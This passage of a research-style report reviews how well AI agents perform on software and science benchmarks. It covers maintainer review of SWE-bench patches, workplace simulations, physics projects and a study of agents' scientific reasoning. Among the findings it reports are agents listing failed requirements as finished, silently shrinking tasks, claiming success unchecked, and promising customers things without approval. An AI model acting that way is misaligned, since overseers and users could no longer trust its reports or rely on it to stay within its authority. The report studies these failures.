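The benchmark may also increasingly overstate progress, though METR considers the evidence weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but the standard error is 5.5 points, and in scikit-learn acceptance rose faster than test scores. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference is 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

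### Why they rejected passing patches

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, some broke other parts of the project, and some worked but were badly written. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't actually work. Claude 4 Opus passed even more tests, but maintainers accepted hardly any more patches, because most of the additional passing ones were badly written.

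The maintainers reviewed 60 passing patches from Claude 4 Opus, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker at it, but the tests barely distinguished the three models. SWE-bench doesn't reward code quality, so Anthropic's improvement is hard to explain if benchmark scores alone decide what companies work on. More likely, Anthropic improved it because paying customers have to maintain the code.

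An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, described the defects in more detail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't implement the core function correctly.

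A patch that fails review can still save time. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the four patches that passed the tests mergeable, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers needed for a typical task. The repair estimates are rough guesses by people who didn't maintain the projects, and they exclude the time needed to find the problems.

METR suggests that the documentation and readability of models' code may lag because the models were trained to pass tests. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, since the agents may not have known what the maintainers wanted. In the March study, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

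METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas a human developer would revise the patch and resubmit it. The maintainers couldn't run tests or automated style checks, though METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the study can't show whether acceptance has risen along with scores on Verified, which have since reached 97%.

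The study weakens the common use of rising SWE-bench scores as evidence that coding agents can replace human reviewers. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that they can, and presents the rise in scores as its most direct evidence. But through at least 2025, human reviewers were still finding serious faults in patches that had passed the benchmark.

### One issue in 27, or three tasks in five

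METR assumed in its calculation that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues. The maintainers found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit seems to contradict this, since it found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it reviewed.

OpenAI and METR chose their samples differently. OpenAI audited tasks that its o3 model kept failing, and a good model may keep failing a task because the test is unfair. The flawed tasks it found make up only 16.4% of the whole benchmark. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and METR neither searched for suspicious tasks nor sampled at random.

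OpenAI and METR also counted different things. OpenAI checked whether a task's tests and description were fair to someone who solves it correctly, while METR checked whether the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would merge. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad, and maintainers accepted only about 40% of the patches that passed. At that rate, if ten of the 27 issues had unfair tests, METR might have found only about four acceptable patches among the failures.

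One is fewer than four, but 27 issues are too few to be conclusive. Even with a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%, which would shrink METR's gap from 24 points to about 12. So the tests can be too strict on a minority of tasks, as OpenAI found, and still be too lenient overall.

### Change requests written by engineers

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on larger tasks. Engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote its 100 change requests for codebases they knew well. The median request is 148 words long, similar to a SWE-bench issue, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with about 15 on SWE-bench. The engineers could not reuse bugs with public fixes, so a model can't have memorized the solutions.

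Each task has a list of weighted criteria, and an agent earns partial credit for the ones it meets. The author can mark a criterion as essential, so that failing it caps the score, for example at 60%. On some tasks, certain violations, such as changing the project's own tests, reduce the score to zero.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, while five other models scored between 32% and 47%. But Opus earned full credit in only 26.6% of its runs. It completed 47 tasks at least once in five attempts but only nine every time, so someone who can compare several attempts will get much more out of it than someone who relies on one.

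The caps and zeros were meant to represent what a maintainer would refuse to merge, but they lowered Opus's score by only 3.7 points. Most of the credit it missed was for behavior it hadn't implemented correctly. This doesn't show that code quality is no longer a problem, because nearly all the criteria are programs that check what the software does, and those judged by a language model carry less than 1% of the total weight. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a maintainer would like the code from a run that earned full credit.

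The researchers selected tasks that leading models found hard, so Opus's score of 67.3% probably understates how well it would do on ordinary requests. But they also discarded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output. Opus had 27 such runs, and repeating them probably raised its score a little.

### Finding out what to build

Engineers often have to work out what a change should do before they can write it. The screening of SWE-bench Verified largely removed this step from the benchmark. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) restores it by placing agents in a simulated software company. Each of the 101 assignments begins with a brief handoff. The agent has to find the remaining requirements in workplace records or get them from 26 simulated colleagues, and some of the information conflicts.

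These assignments are also very large. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines across 60 files on average, and that an agent has eight hours. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behavior but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar gap in a test by the payments company Stripe, in which agents connect software to its payment system.

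| Test and model | Partial credit or tests passed | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% of runs |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE, GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% of runs |
| SWE-CoWork, Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 assignments |
| SWE-CoWork, GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 assignments |
| Stripe Evals, average | 78.1% | 29.4% of runs |

On average, Opus sent 93% of its first questions about an item on the project board to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague asked it to wait, it often failed to follow up, and Cornelißen counts 153 such cases out of 450. Its handoff notes listed 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them, nearly a third, failed their tests.

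Better questions alone wouldn't have raised the completion rate. With the complete requirements from the start, GPT-6 Astra passed about 79% of the tests but completed no more assignments than before. All-or-nothing scoring is part of the reason. If an assignment had ten requirements and an agent met each one 79% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 9% of the time. An agent that meets most requirements will therefore still complete few large assignments.

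It is also unclear how well people would do. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) compares several workplace tests and lists no human attempts at SWE-CoWork's assignments. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that human developers had merged, so 8% is hard to interpret without a human score. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also played the colleagues in the assignments, and real colleagues might be more or less helpful.

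A model can score nearly perfectly on SWE-bench Verified and still hardly ask questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro is one of the top three models on Verified, but in SWE-CoWork it sent its colleagues an average of zero messages, learned about 2% of what they knew, and completed at most one assignment.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, do ask. Their lead suggests that the best new agents are getting better at clarifying requirements, although the comparison covers different companies' models in a single month rather than successive versions. Other tests could track this better over time. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests whether agents can clarify incomplete requests from clients, and *SWE-Together* (2026) replays real programming sessions with a simulated user and records how much correction an agent needs.

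### Working with colleagues

Besides getting information from other people, engineers have to divide up work with them, keep their promises and avoid undoing each other's changes. *CooperBench* (January 2026) gave pairs of agents related features to build in the same codebase. Their success rate was on average 30% lower than when one agent built both features. The paired agents sent vague or badly timed messages, and even when they communicated well, they departed from what they had agreed to do.

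The newest agents do much better in simulated offices, though these tests involve little programming. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated workdays, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%. On CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 68.2% of tasks in a single attempt, but it completed only 50.0% in every one of three attempts.

Barres and colleagues found that some of the remaining failures may persist as models become more capable. Letting models reason for longer led to 30% fewer failures to take a required action, but only 10% fewer failures to hold back, such as promising a customer something without approval. Agents are probably improving faster at getting work done with colleagues than at judging when not to act.

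### Looking after code over time

Unlike an engineer, an agent on SWE-bench never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier work. In real projects, a shortcut that saves an hour today may add a week of work next year. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures this by having agents make a series of changes, and finds that quality problems accumulate. In the Agentic AI Foundation's September 2026 interview *Dex Horthy*, Horthy argues that unattended agents still ruin healthy codebases even though models have improved. His company, HumanLayer, is built around that argument, so he has a commercial interest in it.

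However, the main problem may be broken features rather than messy code. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agent Debt Is Broken Behavior, Not Messy Code* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarizes two studies in which agents solved fewer tasks when building on other agents' code than when building on human code. In CodeThread, standard measures of maintainability didn't explain the difference. In SWE-Maintain, two thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed tests of earlier features. When the inherited code passed those tests, the disadvantage was too small to distinguish from zero.

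If those results hold up, developers could prevent much of the damage by rerunning all the old tests after every change, which takes few resources and is easy to automate. The results also give reason to ask whether the standards of METR's maintainers will continue to matter. People want short, conventional code partly because they have to read it. In its 2025 study, METR thought it somewhat unlikely that agents could manage without such standards, because good documentation and clear structure become more useful to anyone as a project grows.

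There is less evidence of progress on maintenance than on the other gaps. For a fair comparison, researchers would have successive models maintain the same project for months, then ask the project's maintainers whether they would want to keep the result.

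## Whether skill at code carries over to science

Much of modern research consists of writing and running programs, so an agent that is good at software might also be good at science. If the skill carries over, the heavy investment in coding does less harm to other fields than critics of benchmarks fear. Several tests of scientific agents now exist, but many are largely coding tests.

### What science benchmarks ask agents to do

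Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built *CORE-Bench* from 90 published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 102 data-analysis tasks from fields such as bioinformatics and computational chemistry. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) splits 80 research problems into 338 smaller ones. OpenAI made two tests of machine learning work. In *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), agents enter 75 past Kaggle contests, and in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), they replicate 20 research papers from scratch.

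| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it hands in | How the grader works |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, Hard level | A paper's code and data, with a short guide | Answers to questions about what the code produces | A program compares the answers with results from earlier runs |
| ScienceAgentBench | An instruction and a dataset, sometimes with expert advice | A Python program | A program runs it and checks the results, and a language model judges any figures |
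| SciCode | Descriptions of the functions to write, sometimes with scientific background | Python functions | Numerical tests |
| MLE-bench | A contest's description and data | A file of predictions | A program scores the predictions and compares them with human entries |
| PaperBench | A paper, with clarifications | Code and a script that reruns the experiments | The grader runs the script, and a language model marks the work against a detailed checklist |

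SciCode is the closest to SWE-bench, since both use tests to decide whether code is correct. Wang and colleagues, who mapped agent benchmarks to jobs, list MLE-bench under software engineering, not science. PaperBench is closer to research, but its agents start from a paper that already explains which experiments to run and reports their results. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) says that benchmarks like SciCode and ScienceAgentBench measure demanding prerequisites for research, and points out that their designers already know the expected result.

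A model that does well on both SWE-bench and SciCode has shown that it can write code for two kinds of problem. Finding out whether its skill extends beyond coding requires tests in which the code is only a means to a scientific result.

### Fifty calculations and the Riemann hypothesis

Some of the best evidence for transfer comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A world expert working without AI could do a typical one in about a day or less, but physicists from neighboring fields would need much longer. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

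For example, one problem concerns black strings, which are elongated relatives of black holes. A published paper works out a similar case in five dimensions, and the agent has to work it out in four. It must find the paper, adapt the equations, write a program that solves them without breaking down at the endpoints, and calculate the answer from the solution. The programming is routine for a good coding agent, but the agent also has to understand a very terse question and change the equations correctly.

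GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, solved 46. The researchers at first marked Astra wrong on several more problems, but the experts checked and found that the errors were in their own solutions. The one problem Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Without web access, Astra still solved 46, which suggests that it has memorized much of the physics literature.

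Each agent had only one run, so a gap of three problems between two agents means little. Some contributors had also used AI to help solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked.

In mathematics the link with programming is more direct, because a Lean proof is itself code. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow, among the important open problems that AI agents have solved. OpenAI released that solution with a formal proof in September 2026. On November 20, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified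 it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

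These results show that models trained heavily on checkable tasks can do more than routine work. But neither proof shows that skill at software helped a model find the mathematical ideas, since AI companies also train their models on mathematics.

The software that scientists use to run these models is more modest evidence that skill at code carries over. The best results in theoretical physics came from Codex and Claude Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic built for programmers. Searching files, running programs and reading errors evidently also works for doing calculations.

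### A common factor in the scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Researchers measure this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied it to dozens of openly available models and a handful of standard tests, including the coding test HumanEval. A single combination accounted for about 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. With a common factor that strong, a model's coding ability would be a good guide to its ability at other tasks.

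The remaining fifth matters more when comparing the leading models of a single year. Ruan and colleagues' models ranged from very small to very large, and large models are better at nearly everything. A single year's leading models are much more alike in size, so the common factor explains less of the difference between them and individual strengths explain more. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analyzed more recent models and also found a dominant general component, but a second component set Anthropic's models apart. They were better at working as agents, and worse at mathematics and at interpreting images, than their general level would suggest.

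A common factor in benchmark scores does not show that practice at coding improves other skills. Companies train each new model on code, mathematics and science together, usually with more computing power than the last one, so all its scores can rise without any skill carrying over. In the SWE-RL experiment, which trained a model specifically on software repairs, the mathematics score rose by only 2.8 points.

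### From olympiad questions to research projects

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how far success on exam questions extends to research. The public version of this OpenAI benchmark has 100 olympiad-style questions, written by former medalists and team coaches, and 60 research questions, written by scientists who have a PhD or are working toward one. An olympiad question has a short answer, such as a number or a formula. A research question is one part of a larger project and should take at least three to five hours. A language model marks the answer against a ten-point checklist, and an answer needs at least seven points to count as a success.

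GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research questions. The Decoder reports similar gaps for Claude Opus 4.5 (71% and 18%) and Grok 4 (66.2% and 16%). The olympiad and research scores aren't directly comparable, because a research answer that earns six points for sound partial work counts as a failure. OpenAI also discarded or rewrote questions that its own models answered well. Nobody has measured how human scientists would do.

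Newer models have nearly mastered the exam questions. *ScienceArena* (2026) reports that the best ones reach gold-medal scores on olympiad exams in physics, chemistry and biology, and beat the human winner on some physics and biology exams. Several harder tests underrated the models, according to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Experts examined apparent failures on six benchmarks and traced most of them to mistakes in the questions, the reference answers or the grading. After they repaired 29 of the 50 condensed matter physics problems in CMT-Benchmark and dropped one, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%.

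GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from 47% on all 202 questions to 79% on the 116 that remained after flawed ones were dropped. This increase needs caution because the experts had looked for flaws only among questions that the model failed on every attempt, so dropping flawed questions was almost bound to raise its score.

Whole research projects are still much harder. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks that 42 physicists made from their own research. The agent receives any data it needs and a short brief like the one a supervisor might give at the start of a project. It has ten hours to choose a method, do the work, and hand in numerical results and a scientific paper. A program checks the numbers, then another AI agent checks the paper and the record of the work for anything the physicist considers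 essential. The work must pass both checks.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 27.4% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2%. Astra got all the required numbers right in just 39.3% of its runs, so the papers weren't the only obstacle. The same model in the same scaffold had solved 98% of Chandra and colleagues' calculations. When the physicists read Astra's failed runs, they found poor scientific judgment and a lack of rigor far more often than mistakes in the physics.

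These pass rates are probably a little low. In an earlier round, the physicists judged that nine of Astra's 168 runs had failed because of grading faults. Nobody tested people under the same conditions, although the physicists' own papers scored 96.2% on the parts of the checklists that apply to a manuscript.

Other tests of complete projects have given similar results. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes 97 scientific workflows in fields from chemistry to medical imaging. GPT-5.6 Sol earned full credit on only 20.6% of them. Ai2 (2026) found that agents on its AstaBench did reasonably well at searching the literature or running code, but much worse at carrying an idea through to the end.

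### Which coding scores predict research scores

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives coding scores for five of the models in FrontierPhysics. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents do jobs through a command line, the five rank in the same order as on FrontierPhysics. If the two skills were unrelated, the chance of identical rankings would be 1 in 120.

On another coding test, DeepSWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8%, almost the same as Astra's 74.1%, but it passed none of its 168 physics runs. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol lead SWE-bench Verified with scores within a point of one another, but on FrontierPhysics they passed 9.5%, 0.6% and 7.1% of their runs. Coding scores this close can't be used to predict which models will be good at research.

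OpenAI's figures also show in which sciences performance improved along with coding from one model to the next. The table adds results from You and colleagues for the same two models.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 37.3% | 57.9% | +20.6 |
| FrontierPhysics | Physics projects | 7.1% | 23.2% | +16.1 |
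| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Advanced mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | +14.6 |
| GeneBench Pro | Genetics | 32.3% | 37.1% | +4.8 |
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% | +1.9 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software | 72.7% | 74.1% | +1.4 |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% | +0.4 |

Scores in physics and mathematics rose along with scores on command-line work, but scores in biology and medicinal chemistry hardly changed. This comparison covers only two models, so it can't establish a rule, and faulty questions may be holding down the life-science scores, as they did in physics. Still, we would expect this pattern if skills from coding and mathematics help mostly in fields where researchers can do most of the work by calculation.

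### Conflicting results on reproducing papers

Two tests of whether agents could reproduce published research had very different results in late 2025. The best agent on CORE-Bench's Hard level had scored 21% in 2024. In December 2025, the benchmark's developers declared it solved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in their original scaffold, 78% in Claude Code, and 95% after people corrected grading mistakes. But *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) had reported in October that even the best models scored under 20% at reproducing results from astrophysics papers.

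CORE-Bench gives the agent the original researchers' code, so the agent only has to install it, run it and read the output. In ReplicationBench, the agent has to write the analysis itself from the paper and the data. The results could both hold if agents had become good at running other people's programs but were still poor at reconstructing a method from a description. ReplicationBench's models were also older than Opus 4.5, so some of the gap may reflect a few months of progress.

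Newer results suggest that agents have since become much better at reconstructing published work, at least in a computational field. In *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents papers on quantum computing and related subjects and asked them to rebuild the method and reproduce a particular result. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code succeeded on about 93% of 59 papers.

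However, the agents worked from corrected papers. Du and colleagues started with 60 papers and found problems in 18. One left out a step needed to obtain its numbers, and another described a setting that its own code didn't use. A third claimed to plot the variance of a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1, which can't exceed 0.25, but the figure showed 0.49 because the code had calculated something else. Experts repaired the descriptions where they could and dropped the third paper. Like the screening of SWE-bench Verified, this made the test fairer but also removed a difficulty that people face in practice.

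Weaker agents often failed by reducing the size of the problem without saying so, replacing the required calculation with a less demanding one, or reporting success without comparing their result with the paper's. Despite its near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro reproduced only about 49% of the papers with the scaffold DeepSeek built for its own models and 48% with mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold from the SWE-bench team. Five other scaffolds did worse, and Du and colleagues conclude that scaffolds tuned on other tasks don't transfer to their field. But their figures for mini-SWE-agent suggest that a simple scaffold may transfer better than an elaborate one.

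### METR's time horizon and forecasts about science

People who forecast what AI will do for science often start from METR's time horizon, which measures progress by the length of the jobs that agents can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR recorded or estimated how long skilled people need for 170 tasks, most of them in software. They had models attempt the tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

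P(success) = logistic(*β* · (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. So a model with a horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take people an hour.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The new tasks still largely involve software.

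In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR checked whether other kinds of work follow the same trend. Horizons for software, competition mathematics and difficult science questions were between 50 minutes and a few hours, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR used GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, to represent science, so the comparison provides very little evidence about research.

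A forecast for research therefore depends heavily on which field's trend the forecaster uses. FrontierPhysics reports that its physicists spent more than 8,000 hours on the original projects, or over 140 hours per task. A horizon of 27 hours would have to double about 2.4 times to reach 140. That would take under nine months at the software rate but about four years at the self-driving rate. If the horizon for research is now 40 times shorter than the one for software, agents would need another 19 months even at the software rate.

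Hours are also a poor measure of how hard research is for an agent. The physicists' 140 hours probably include false starts and time spent deciding what to study, some of which the agent avoids because the benchmark gives it a brief. Laboratory projects also include the kind of waiting that slows battery tests. Kwa and colleagues themselves found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length.

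A forecaster could reasonably use the software trend for jobs that resemble METR's tasks, such as writing a simulation or analyzing a clean dataset. For a whole research project, pass rates on tests like FrontierPhysics are a better starting point, though nobody has tracked them long enough to fit a trend.

### The scientific work that the tests cover

Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in a physicist's work. Someone first has to develop a theory, ask a good question about it, and turn the question into a calculation. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier problem that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, current agents are bad at changing direction like this, and when asked to suggest problems, the agents dwell on details that physicists find dull. The researchers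 haven't measured either weakness and acknowledge that others may have had different experiences.

Agents have been shown to perform well only in the later stages of research. They can run published code, carry out specialized calculations, write proofs that a computer can check, and rebuild a computational method from a good description. Given a broad question and ten hours, the best agents also complete about a quarter of the projects in FrontierPhysics. But a physicist has already decided that each question is worth asking and knows what a correct result looks like.

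None of these tests has an agent handle a sample or operate an instrument. FrontierScience uses only text and lists laboratory work and the invention of new research directions among the things it leaves out. Experimental projects in FrontierPhysics come with any data the agent needs.

Skill at code may help least in the laboratory, because much of what experimenters know isn't written down. Bisht and colleagues give the example of manufacturing routes for battery materials, which can repeatedly produce impurities that the published instructions don't mention. Journals also rarely publish failed experiments, so models mostly can't learn from them. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a simple machine-learning model on a laboratory's unpublished failures as well as its successes, and it was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals. The model was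 far less capable than today's agents, but it was trained on records of failures that their training data mostly lack.

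## Whether correct results show scientific competence

Most science benchmarks give full credit for a correct answer, whether the agent formed a hypothesis, tested it and ruled out the alternatives or just remembered the answer from a textbook. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined how agents reached their answers as well as whether the answers were right. They concluded that current agents can carry out scientific procedures but don't reason in the way that makes science self-correcting.

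The study covers more than 25,000 runs by three models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download. Each model ran in two simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its tool calls in one stream of text. In the other, it makes structured tool calls through its provider's interface.

The tasks come from eight domains. Four mostly involve carrying out known procedures: simulating molecules, building model surfaces for catalysis, training a program to predict material properties, and operating a real atomic force microscope. Three require the agent to discover something hidden: the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution, or the layout of an electrical circuit. Planning a chemical synthesis falls in between. LamaLab's *Corral*, the software framework behind the study, keeps agents and tasks separate, so other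 researchers can test a new model on the same problems.

### What the unknown-ions task requires

In the ions task, the agent receives a simulated sample and has to name the ions dissolved in it. It can add reagents, filter out solids, measure acidity, test the color of a flame, and look up the colors of known compounds. A program uses thermodynamic data to calculate what would happen. The sample is small and each flame test uses a milliliter, so the agent can't try everything. The easiest version has three to five possible ions that behave very differently, while the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react alike.

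Suppose the sample contains a single metal, and adding hydrochloric acid produces a white solid. The metal could be silver, lead or mercury(I), which all form white solids with the acid. A chemist would look for a test that distinguishes them, such as adding ammonia to the solid. The solid should dissolve if the metal is silver, stay white if it is lead, and turn black if it is mercury(I). A chemist who expected silver but saw the solid turn black would switch to the mercury hypothesis and ideally confirm it with a different kind of test.

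An agent could skip all this and guess silver as soon as the white solid appeared. The grader checks only the final list of ions, so a lucky guess earns the same mark as a careful investigation.

### Turning runs into graphs

To find out what the agents did along the way, Ríos-García and colleagues turned a sample of runs into graphs. They used only ReAct runs, because those include written reasoning. The full set contained 626 runs, far fewer than the 25,000 in the study as a whole. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labeling in two passes:

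1. It read each run in overlapping stretches of 20 messages and marked every hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment and commitment to an answer, with a supporting quotation.
2. It drew arrows between these items, for example from a hypothesis to the test that addresses it, from evidence to a hypothesis it contradicts, or from an old hypothesis to the one that replaces it.

The researchers then searched the graphs for particular patterns. In a graph of the chemist's work, arrows would lead from the silver hypothesis to the ammonia test and from the test to the black solid. The black solid would contradict the silver hypothesis, and a last arrow would lead from that hypothesis to mercury. The researchers call this pattern refutation-driven belief revision. If no arrow led onward from the black solid, they would count the run as a case of ignored evidence.

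| Pattern | All runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence ignored | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief revised during the run | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A belief revised after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

In one run, Claude proposed that an unknown molecule was a particular isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the ester as its answer. In another run, it requested a list of 20 possible structures, which included the correct one, and then guessed without using the list.

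Ríos-García and colleagues also found that the graphs looked much the same across tasks. Agents ignored some evidence in 82% of the runs that followed known procedures and in 60% of those that required discovery. They rarely ran several tests of one hypothesis in either kind of run.

### What the percentages measure

The 68% figure counts a run as ignoring evidence if the pattern occurs even once, so it can be high even when agents use most of their evidence. If an agent made 15 observations per run and had a 93% chance of using each one, about two thirds of its runs would still count. Longer runs have more chances to count, which may be why Claude, the most successful of the three models and the one that made the most tool calls, also has the highest rate. The labeling rules also treat every tool message as evidence, including confirmations that a file was saved, which a scientist wouldn't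 be expected to draw conclusions from.

The labeling could also have missed some uses of evidence. Claude was told to leave out any arrow it was unsure of, and it saw only 20 messages at a time, so it could easily miss that the agent used an observation much later. Three experts reviewed 25 runs and agreed with Claude's labels 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. But they were judging the labels and arrows Claude had drawn, so their agreement doesn't measure how often it missed an arrow and made evidence look ignored.

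A low rate of revision isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Unresolved contradictions are a better sign of trouble. They appeared in 23% of Claude's runs, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS's. Claude revised a belief after contrary evidence in 41% of its runs, so it often did respond to contradictions. The appendix also gives revision rates of 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, but those can't be reconciled with the overall figure of 26%.

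The study shows that these agents sometimes dismissed or overlooked decisive evidence, but not how often they did so when the evidence mattered.

### Scores, and the chance of succeeding every time

The scores don't depend on any labeling of the reasoning. The table gives the best result that any combination of model and scaffold achieved.

| Task | Smallest or most guided version | Broadest version |
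|---|---|---|
| Building catalyst surfaces | 100% | Only one version |
| Predicting material properties | 100% | Only one version |
| Simulating molecules | 80% | 70% |
| Operating the microscope | 100% | 40% |
| Planning a synthesis | 88% | 38% |
| Inferring a circuit | 73% | Only one version |
| Identifying ions | 60% | 28% |
| Finding a molecule's structure | 42% | 39% |

Ríos-García and colleagues write that even the best agents scored below 60% on the broadest versions of the ions and structure tasks, where the scores were 28% and 39%. But the need for hypotheses doesn't explain all of the difficulty. Claude worked out hidden circuits 73% of the time, but its success with the microscope dropped from 100% to zero once it had to choose more of the settings itself.

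A laboratory also needs to know whether an agent will succeed consistently. The study measures this with the probability that *k* separate attempts at a task all succeed. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, this probability is

*p*^*k*

An agent that succeeds half the time has a 6% chance of succeeding four times in a row and a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row. On the ions and structure tasks, the measured probability of succeeding on every attempt fell below 5% after four to six attempts. This steep fall mostly results from the modest success rate, but it shows why an agent that is right half the time is a poor basis for an automated laboratory.

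The researchers also tried to help agents by starting them partway through an earlier successful run. One or two good steps were enough to raise success at predicting material properties. On the ions, structure and synthesis tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Starting them near the end of a failed run cut success on the ions and structure tasks to 12% or less, so agents rarely recovered from the earlier run's mistaken reasoning.

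### Reasoning ability, the base model and the scaffold

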